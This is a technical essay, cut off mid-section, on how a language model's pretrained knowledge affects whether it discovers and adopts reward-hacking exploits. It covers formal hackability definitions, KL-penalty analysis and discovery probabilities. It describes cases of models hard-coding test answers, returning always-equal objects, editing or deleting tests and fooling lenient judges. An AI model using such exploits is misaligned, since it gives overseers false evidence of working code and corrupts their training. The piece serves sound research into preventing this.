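# How an optimizer's prior knowledge affects whether a reward gets hacked

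## Rewards, exploits and the question of who is searching

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system in training raises its score without doing the task that its designers built the score to measure. The term is used in reinforcement learning, where a system attempts a task repeatedly, receives a number for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned the higher numbers. Researchers also call this specification gaming, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 cases of it in *Specification gaming*.

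A flaw in the scoring does no damage until an agent finds it during training. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the world has to find it by trial and error. Many of the systems that now learn from rewards are language models, which have already learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about how people and programs cheat. Can a model that already knows the common tricks exploit a reward that uninformed agents did not?

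### How a reward shapes behaviour

The system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response. For a game-playing agent, a response is a series of moves; for a language model, it is a piece of text. Training samples responses from the policy, called rollouts, and scores them. An update then makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The policy learns only from these rollouts, not from examples of correct responses, so the update cannot directly reinforce a behaviour that never appears in one.

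The procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the arithmetic. For each question the policy writes 16 answers. The training code compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of an answer. Suppose one answer in a group of sixteen earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The success gets an advantage of nearly 4, and each failure gets about −0.25. If fifteen succeed instead, each success gets only about 0.25. Rare successes therefore have a large effect on the update, and the formula doesn't account for how an answer earned its reward.

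The proxy reward is the number that training computes. It approximates the true reward, which is what the designers wanted. An exploit is a behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task, and a policy hacks its reward when exploits raise the proxy while the true reward stagnates or falls. Formal versions of this definition exist, but one early case is enough to illustrate the idea.

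*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent they trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

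A searcher with no prior knowledge could probably have found this exploit easily. A boat that steers almost at random will occasionally hit a target and raise its score, and a learner can build up from single hits to a loop without knowing what a race is. Prior knowledge can steer a system away from an exploit as well as towards one. Clark and Amodei proposed it as one remedy, because nearly all humans try to complete the course and an agent that first learned to imitate them would do so too.

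### What pretraining adds

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to responses when reward training begins. An agent trained from scratch also has a prior, but it contains almost no knowledge, so the agent starts by pressing buttons almost at random.

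Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* credits prior knowledge with much of reinforcement learning's later achievements. OpenAI had earlier used reinforcement learning to master the computer game Dota and control robotic hands, but it never came close to building agents that could use a computer or navigate the web. Yao argues that it lacked the common sense and linguistic knowledge that pretraining supplies, which may matter more than either the learning algorithm or the environment.

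Yao was writing about useful skills, but the text that models learn them from covers ways of passing a software test dishonestly as well as how to write programs and how tests work. It may well include the story of the boat in the lagoon, which has been on the open web since 2016. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) deliberately imitated this kind of exposure by training models on some 70,000 invented documents about three coding exploits, including a blog post about misusing a configuration file of a Python testing tool. They think such documents could easily slip into ordinary pretraining data, and may already have done so.

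### Rewards that a program can check

This knowledge matters most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. A checking function gives a fixed reward (10 points in that report) if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The training objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to its prior.

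*Tulu 3* applied the method to mathematics and to instructions with checkable constraints. For programming competitions, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward based on running the policy's program against predefined test cases. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes other designs in which the reward is proportional to the number of tests passed.

Correct code is the true reward here, and passing the tests is the proxy. DeepSeek has changed its position on how far to trust that proxy. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) observes that some problems come with few test cases, which do not cover everything a correct program must do. The team therefore trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts the score, and used its output instead of the raw test result. Seven months later, *DeepSeek-R1* rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks, arguing that they are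 susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests try 7, 8, 13 and 20. A program that stores and returns those four answers gets the full reward. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave language models tests that contradicted the written task. Some models stored the expected answers in this way, some returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, and others edited the tests. Editing the tests is reward tampering, the kind of reward hacking that changes the reward's code, inputs or record.

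According to Lambert's book, RLVR usually uses no learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimization in these domains. That seems too optimistic for code. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists what researchers have seen coding models do after reinforcement learning: overwrite unit tests, replace scoring functions while the program runs, delete the checks inside a test, or end the program early so that it appears to pass. A boat can drift into a lagoon, but a policy that picked characters at random would almost never produce an exploit such as a Python class whose equality check always returns true. A model trained on a lot of Python might write one in a few lines.

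### Three claims inside the word "hackable"

People who call a reward hackable may mean any of the following:

1. **Existence.** Some behaviour earns high proxy reward without doing the task.
2. **Discovery.** This optimizer can find that behaviour within its budget of rollouts and training steps.
3. **Use.** This optimizer will come to use it.

The optimizer is the whole search process, which consists of the starting policy and the procedure that changes it. Two runs of the same algorithm from different starting models are therefore different optimizers.

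The optimizer may well affect whether an exploit is found, but not whether it exists. The program with four stored answers passes the tests even if no policy ever writes it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution to a slightly flawed specification, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to the intended outcome. Their point concerns the strength of the search, but a well-informed starting point could have the same effect without a better algorithm, because it puts the intricate solution among the first things the policy tries.

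The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts. An exploit that the policy wrote once in 100,000 attempts would appear about fifty times, even if training never reinforced it. At a rate of one in a billion, it would most likely never appear, and the flaw in the reward would go unnoticed.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) distinguishes experimentally between whether an exploit exists and whether the policy finds it. The reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared the policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some judges accepted a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. The policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such responses, and only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the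 14 patterns studied. In one run against a vulnerable judge, it produced 5 such responses in 76,800 attempts, and hacking did not take hold.

The researchers then mixed the patterns into the policy's fine-tuning examples beforehand, at shares of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent each, and varied which pattern got which share. The judge stayed the same, but the pattern that took over first changed with the starting policy. In all 12 runs in which hacking occurred, the winning pattern had the highest product of how often the policy wrote it before training and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the winner in only 6 of the 12. This is good evidence that the prior helps decide which flaw a policy exploits. It is weaker evidence about knowledge in the ordinary sense, because the fine-tuning made the policy more likely to write certain strings without teaching it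 any facts about judges.

A policy can occasionally produce an exploit without coming to rely on it. In the same experiments, hacking became common only on hard problems. On easy problems, where honest answers already earned most of the reward, exploits stayed rare even though the policy sometimes wrote them and the judge accepted them. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. The initial frequency of hacking helps predict that step, but the training recipe also matters, and a suitable one may delay widespread hacking while the model keeps learning the task.

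### Knowledge, capability and propensity

The prior knowledge that matters for discovering an exploit is the probability the policy already gives to using it. A model may describe an exploit accurately when asked and still be very unlikely to use it in the middle of a coding task. The useful measure is the baseline rate, the share of responses to the training tasks that use a given exploit before reward training begins. Golechha and colleagues' invented documents implanted knowledge of the exploits, but before any reinforcement learning the models were mostly no more likely to use them.

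*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. For exploits, capability means being able to work one out or carry one out. A model that has never seen the equality-check trick might derive it from the rules of Python after a few failed submissions, and from the outside this would look just like recall. Conversely, a model's training text sometimes describes a trick that the model cannot turn into working code.

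Propensity is how readily a model uses an exploit that it knows and could carry out. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that propensity needs its own measurements because it behaves differently from capability. More capability makes success on a task more likely, whereas too much or too little of a tendency such as risk aversion can hurt performance. They add that common tests fail to separate the two whenever the questions vary in difficulty, and they kept their own questions easy so that failures would reflect tendencies and not lack of skill. The term does not have a settled meaning, and Lyu and colleagues use "propensity" for the baseline rate, at which a policy writes a pattern.

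Models that are equally able to find exploits can differ widely in how often they use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on two models that were fine-tuned on some exploits and then tested on new ones. Each found about 35 percent of the new exploits when told to look, but without that instruction one still exploited about 25 percent of cases and the other fewer than 5 percent. A single model's behavior can vary as much when only the prompt changes, which doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge or skill. GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when Zhong and colleagues replaced a loose prompt with one that told the model to stop and report faulty tests.

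More capable models do not reliably cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they tended to, but newer Claude models were an exception. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports testing later models on hacking exercises with explicit limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. The institute suspects that much of the difference between models comes from how developers train them.

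The boat in the lagoon and a language model writing Python differ in knowledge, capability, propensity, task and reward, so comparing them cannot show what knowledge contributed. To isolate the effect of knowledge, an experimenter has to keep the reward, tasks and training procedure fixed, change what the starting model knows, and check that the change did not also make the model more capable or more willing to exploit the reward.

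## What it means to call a reward hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking, which does not depend on how an optimizer searches for policies. Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimize a proxy. They began with the easier question of whether a policy could ever improve on the proxy while getting worse by the true reward. They assumed nothing about the path training takes, because reinforcement learning is hard to predict and a policy's proxy reward can jump suddenly.

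Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average scores of a policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one score and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable relative to it. Ties do not count as disagreement, so a reward that gives every policy the same score, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, is unhackable but useless. Two rewards that rank all the policies in the same order, called equivalent, are also unhackable. The interesting case is between these two, where a proxy loses some information about the true reward but never reverses a comparison.

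Their example is a robot that earns one point of true reward for each room it cleans: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot cannot partly clean a room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but earns half the true reward. Here, a proxy can safely leave out rooms only if their combined true reward is no greater than that of any single room it still counts.

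### Three programs and four tests

Whether a reward is hackable depends as much on the set of policies as on the proxy and true rewards. In the earlier prime-number task, with its tests on 7, 8, 13 and 20, suppose the proxy is the share of tests passed and the true reward is the share of whole numbers from 1 to 100 that the program classifies correctly. Each of the following policies always writes one particular program.

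| Policy | What its program does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Answers "not prime" to everything | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Correct | Checks for divisors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lookup | Returns four stored answers and crashes on any other number | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Stub passes the tests on 8 and 20, and it is right about the 75 numbers up to 100 that are not prime. If Stub and Correct are the only policies in the set, the proxy is unhackable, because moving from Stub to Correct raises both the proxy and the true reward. Adding Lookup makes the proxy hackable even though the tests haven't changed, because moving from Stub to Lookup raises the proxy from 0.50 to 1.00 but cuts the true reward from 0.75 to 0.04.

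Correct and Lookup score the same on the proxy, so the reward doesn't favor either. Which one an optimizer ends up with must depend on something else, such as which program the policy initially writes more often.

### Finite sets and open sets

A stricter proxy solves the problem for these three policies. If the tests cover all 100 numbers and give a reward of 1 only when every answer is right, Stub and Lookup both score 0 and Correct scores 1. This proxy doesn't distinguish Stub from Lookup, but switching from one of the three policies to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

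Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with the true reward but not equivalent to it. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Because a finite set has only finitely many comparisons between policies, there is a first point at which one of them changes, and at that point the two policies tie instead of swapping places. The reward at that point is the required proxy.

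*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted. A policy's visit counts measure how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The guarantee fails if all the policies' visit counts lie on a single line, as they always do for two policies. With only two policies to compare, a proxy must be equivalent if it ranks them in the same order as the true reward, hackable if it reverses the order, or trivial if it ties them.

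A language model assigns each program a probability, so its policy can also be a mixture of programs. Suppose a policy writes Correct 10 percent of the time and Lookup 90 percent of the time. Its average score on the strict tests is 0.10, higher than Stub's 0, but its true reward is only about 0.14, compared with Stub's 0.75. The strict proxy is therefore hackable once policies can mix programs, even if the set of programs stays the same.

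The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. If a policy set contains an open set, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent. An open set is a region of policies where every action probability can be adjusted slightly in any direction. The result holds because average reward is a weighted sum of visit counts, so each reward slopes across the space of visit counts like a tilted plane. If two planes tilt in different directions, some small step goes up on one and down on the other, and an open set always contains such a step. A finite set contains only separate points, so the planes can tilt differently without any step between those points going up on one and down on the other.

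Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score still include an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies does too. By this definition, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable when a policy's probabilities can vary continuously.

That makes the definition a poor predictor of what training will do. Training that raised the strict test score would keep moving probability from Lookup to Correct until the true reward was also high. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward may never be hacked. The definition also counts behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

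### Errors in a learned model of the world

An agent with the right reward can still go wrong if it plans inside a world model, a learned predictor of each action's consequences. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to this case. Two world models are exploitable if some policy $\pi$ ranks above another policy $\pi'$ under one model and below it under the other. On any policy set that contains an open set, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent world models is exploitable.

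The earlier proof does not work for world models, because average reward is not linear in their predictions. The new proof compares the directions in which the two scores increase at each policy. It also covers rewards, so the theorem on open sets follows as a special case. The result for finite sets is less reassuring than before. The paper constructs a task with three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order, so no world model can be safe while ranking them differently.

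The paper then ignores small disagreements. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, measured by total variation distance. Two world models never disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta},$$

where the left side is the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a horizon of 10 steps, this rules out disagreements larger than 0.1, on a scale where the highest possible total is 10. With 100 steps it rules out only those larger than 10, out of a possible 100.

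This guarantee holds on every policy set, so it doesn't depend on the optimizer's prior knowledge. It requires a limit on the error in every situation, including untried ones. The four prime tests have no useful limit of this kind, because they score Lookup 0.96 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Comparing against a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the earlier definition leaves almost no acceptable proxies. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal for the behaviour the designers have in mind, which the paper represents by a reference policy (also called the base policy). A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference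 policy. The proxy is hackable if some policy with the highest possible proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy.

One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. The proxy is average speed, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the reference policy imitates human drivers. For human-like driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But the optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. True reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In all five environments they tried, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated under the reference policy, and optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward.

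The two definitions are nearly equivalent when the policy set contains only the reference policy and the optimized one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this two-policy set to prove that a proxy is not hackable in the earlier sense. This guarantee is much weaker than one about every policy, but it covers the comparison a designer probably cares about most.

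Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde R$ is the proxy, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The left side is the gain in true reward, which is not observable during training. The right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. The symbol $\mu$ stands for how often a policy visits each state and action. For a model that writes a single response, $\mu$ is the probability of each response.

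The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, sums $(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over all state-action pairs. It grows quickly when a policy often does what the reference rarely does. If a policy always gives a response that the reference gives 1 percent of the time, the divergence is 99, and if the reference gives it 0.1 percent of the time, the divergence is 999. Training on the proxy minus a penalty based on this divergence brought the traffic policy's true reward to −1,150, better than the human-like reference.

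The limit applies only to policies that stick to what the reference sometimes does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train policies against the worst true reward that the correlation permits, and they note that this reward can be arbitrarily low in states the reference never visits. Suppose the reference writes Stub half the time and Correct half the time. The four prime tests then correlate perfectly with the true reward, but they are still hackable because Lookup, which the reference never writes, is among the policies with the highest proxy reward.

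### When the reference policy already cheats

A pretrained model is often the natural choice of reference, and one that knows some exploits may already use them occasionally. We can calculate the effect for the three programs by having the reference write Stub half the time and split the other half between Correct and Lookup. The following table gives the change in true reward that the chi-squared result guarantees from switching to Correct every time, followed by the actual change.

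| Lookup's share of the reference | Correlation $r$ | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| 1% | 0.77 | +0.068 | +0.135 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −0.560 | +0.221 |
| 15% | −0.06 | none | +0.269 |

At 1 percent, the result still guarantees an improvement for Correct but not for Lookup. Both earn the same proxy reward, but the penalty for Lookup is nearly ten times as large. At 10 percent, the result no longer guarantees that always writing the correct program is an improvement. Above about 13 percent, the correlation is negative, so the test score no longer qualifies as a proxy.

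The definition also sets a lower standard when the reference policy cheats. A policy that uses Lookup exactly as often as the reference, and is otherwise no worse, does not count as hacking even though it exploits the tests. Laidlaw and colleagues add that their result cannot guarantee any gain if the reference already has the highest possible proxy reward.

The reference may have a subtler flaw when it is a learned imitation of people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to an imitator is a weaker constraint than staying close to the people themselves, because the imitator rules out only what it has learned they would never do. The paper instead proposes a pessimistic imitator, which also rules out what they *might* never do and asks for help. But it may rule out so much that people have to keep stepping in.

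### Why a prior is not a policy set

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies. If we treated a model's prior as that set, Lookup would be missing from an uninformed model's set and present in an informed one's, so hackability would by definition depend on what the model knows.

This reading does not work because a language model, as a prior, gives some probability to every response. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero for a permitted sequence. Only a hard rule in the sampling procedure, such as a ban on certain tokens, can reduce a response's probability to zero. A model that has never seen the Lookup trick can still write it, perhaps once in a trillion attempts.

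The theorem on open sets therefore has the same implication for both models. Skalse and colleagues observe that policies giving every action a positive probability form an open set, and both the informed and the uninformed model belong to it. Wahi proves that the largest possible excess of proxy over true reward is at least as great for a class of policies as for any class it contains. Two models with the same architecture can represent the same policies, however different their pretraining, so this worst case is the same for both.

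The reference policy of Laidlaw and colleagues is closer to a prior. When developers train a language model on human preferences, the reference is usually the model they start from, so its knowledge of exploits can change the correlation and the guarantee, as in the table above. But whether a proxy is hackable depends on the policies with the highest possible proxy reward, and those are the same wherever training begins. A different prior changes what designers compare these policies with. It may also change whether a real training run gets close to them, but the definition of a hackable proxy doesn't consider this.

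### Is hackability relative or absolute?

Many researchers would say that hackability is a property of the reward and the environment, and that prior knowledge only affects how soon an optimizer finds a flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies cases in a way that fits this view. It separates cases where the score itself is wrong from cases where the environment has bugs or missing constraints that let an agent bypass the task, and it has no category for the agent's knowledge. The boundary between the two categories is fuzzy, but the remedy is to revise either the score or the environment.

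*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents, and summarizes earlier work as showing that the gap between proxy and true quality does not depend on the optimizer's intent. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap arises because a score compresses many features of a behaviour into one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score, as Correct and Lookup do. Training then pushes policies to exploit the differences that the score misses.

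The practical argument for this view is that a flaw in a reward can outlast any particular optimizer. A team might call its tests unhackable because a small model never cheated on them, and then reuse them for a larger model. The tests were flawed all along, and calling them hackable from the start would have given the team a reason to repair them.

The reply is that training runs end, so if the policy is very unlikely to write an exploit before its run is over, the delay is as good as safety for that run. Something close to this happened in Lyu and colleagues' run against a vulnerable judge, where hacking did not take hold. Skalse and colleagues also leave room for this reply, suggesting that future work measure hackability in proportion to how likely optimization is to encounter the policies in question.

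Wahi calculates how much it can matter which outputs a proxy reward overrates, using five possible outputs with invented probabilities and scores. The optimizer draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When the proxy overrates two rare outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at about eight draws, then falls towards 0.10 as more draws turn up the rarest output. When the proxy instead overrates the output the model already produces half the time, true reward falls from the start. These are exact calculations on a toy case, so they show that the prior can make this difference but not how often it does in real training.

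The theorems support the absolute view that whether a reward has an exploitable flaw does not depend on the optimizer. But on this view almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, so a designer cannot use it to decide which of two flawed test suites is safer for a particular run. That depends on the optimizer's prior knowledge and budget. Calling a reward hackable relative to what the optimizer knows is therefore defensible as a claim about whether the optimizer will find and use a flaw, but not about whether the flaw exists.

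If a reward is safe only because the optimizer takes too long to find the exploit, a developer can no longer count on that safety after switching to a new model that already writes the exploit occasionally, even if the tests and training budget stay the same.

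## How the prior sets the cost of finding an exploit

Suppose two language models train on the same coding tasks with the same tests, and a certain exploit always passes those tests. Before training, the informed model uses the exploit in one response per thousand and the uninformed model in one per billion. The uninformed model will probably need far more attempts before it samples the exploit. Its policy must also move further from its starting point to adopt the exploit, which matters if training penalizes such movement.

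### The chance of a first use

Let $p$ be the probability that a single rollout uses the exploit. The rollout misses it with probability $1-p$. If $p$ stays constant and the rollouts are independent, all $N$ of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one use is therefore

$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$.

In a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each, or 51,200 rollouts in total, the informed model has a 40 percent chance of using the exploit by the end of step 2 and a 54 percent chance by the end of step 3. The uninformed model has about a 5 in 100,000 chance over the whole run. It would need about 693 million rollouts, or 2.7 million steps, for an even chance. In a run of 5.3 million rollouts, the size of DeepSeek-R1's, the uninformed model would have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding the exploit.

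Real rollouts aren't quite independent, because the model usually attempts each task several times during training. Suppose the informed model cheats on only one task in a hundred, but in a tenth of its attempts at that task. Its average rate is still one in a thousand. If each step includes 16 attempts at each of 16 randomly chosen tasks, the model is more likely than not to have used the exploit by step 6 instead of step 3. This delay is tiny compared with the gap between the two models.

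Researchers use the same formula to measure what a model can do before reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews comparisons in which trained models do better when allowed a few attempts, but the original models often catch up when allowed many. One prominent interpretation is that training mostly makes existing successful behaviours more common. If that is true of honest solutions, it should also be true of exploits, because the update depends only on the reward.

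In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the starting probability. The task was to produce a particular film quotation, and the reward was all or nothing apart from a length penalty. They applied reinforcement learning to each model in its original form and again after fine-tuning it on examples, 20 percent of which contained the quotation. The table shows the share of responses that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

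| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Another set of models, fine-tuned to avoid the quotation, started at 0.00 percent and stayed there. The largest model failed in its original form while the smallest succeeded after fine-tuning, so size did not determine the outcome.

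The formula explains the zeros in the table but not the 10 percent. At a starting rate of 0.48 percent, a model has an even chance of producing the quotation within about 145 rollouts, so Qwen3-1.7B almost certainly sampled it many times and still learned it poorly. A few samples may therefore not be enough, and how many are needed is still an open theoretical question. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that picking the best of $N$ samples works only if the pretrained model gives good responses adequate probability, but it leaves open the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed.

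### Why knowledge helps only if it fits

The informed model's advantage depends on the tests. If they had some other flaw, its habit of trying this exploit would waste rollouts. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a general version of this point. They considered search methods that try one new option at a time and learn only its score. With finitely many options and possible scores, there are finitely many ways to assign scores to options. Summing over every such scoring function $f$, they showed that for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$

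$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where $d_m$ is the sequence of scores seen after $m$ tries. Averaged over all possible scoring functions, no method beats any other, including random search.

For example, a searcher might have three programs to try: an honest attempt, one that returns stored answers, and an empty file. Each can pass or fail, so there are eight possible sets of results. A searcher that tries the stored answers first and the honest attempt next finds a passing program on its first try in four of the eight cases, and within two tries in six. Starting with the empty file instead of the stored answers gives the same totals. Stored answers are the better starting point only if tests that accept them are more common than tests that accept empty files.

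Wolpert and Macready represent a search method by one vector and the probabilities of the different scoring functions by another. Performance is the inner product of the two, so a method does well when it is aligned with the problems it meets. Pretraining can supply such alignment, because the people who write tests for language models learned from much the same examples as the people whose code and complaints appear in the training text.

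The theorem averages over all scoring functions equally, most of which are random noise. Wolpert and Macready say that no practitioner faces such a mixture, so the theorem does not rule out an advantage for informed models on real rewards. It doesn't show that pretrained models have an advantage either. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure in a problem is useless to a search method that does not reflect it, so knowing one testing tool's weaknesses may not help against another tool. The theorem also leaves out methods that use more than the scores of past attempts. A coding model that can read the test file can use it to guide its search, even if it has never seen the exploit before.

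### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty like the one in *Tulu 3*, if $\pi_0$ is the prior, $R(y)$ the proxy reward of response $y$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to that condition and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

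$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and absorbing the terms that are the same for every response into a constant gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy gives each response its prior probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the procedure as updating a belief, with the starting policy as the Bayesian prior and the reward as evidence.

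Now suppose that, for both models, the exploit gets a reward of 1, every other response gets 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The reward multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The informed model's odds rise from about 1 to 1,000 to about 22 to 1, so it uses the exploit in 96 percent of responses. The uninformed model's odds reach only about 2 in 100,000, because its prior odds were much lower.

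We can also see this from the KL penalty. A policy that always uses an exploit of prior probability $p$ has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from its starting point, which is 6.9 for the informed model and 20.7 for the uninformed one. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives penalties of 0.69 and 2.07. The exploit raises reward by about 1, so it is worth adopting only for the informed model.

This protection depends on a strong penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes $\beta = 0.001$ as common. At that value, the factor becomes $e^{1000}$, a number with more than 400 digits, and both models' optimal policies cheat almost every time. But the uninformed model still has only a 5 in 100,000 chance of ever sampling the exploit in a run of 51,200 rollouts. With a weak penalty, the limited number of rollouts protects its reward,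 and adding more weakens that protection.

### Exploits that pay the same as honest work

An exploit usually competes with honest solutions that earn the same reward. Dividing the optimal probabilities of any two responses gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the prior ratio is unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds at any penalty strength, so weakening the penalty does not make a rare solution more likely relative to a common one unless the rare solution has a higher reward.

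The same exploit can therefore be harmless on easy tasks and dominant on hard ones. The informed model tries the exploit once in a thousand responses on every task. The table shows how its optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ changes as the prior probability of an honest solution falls.

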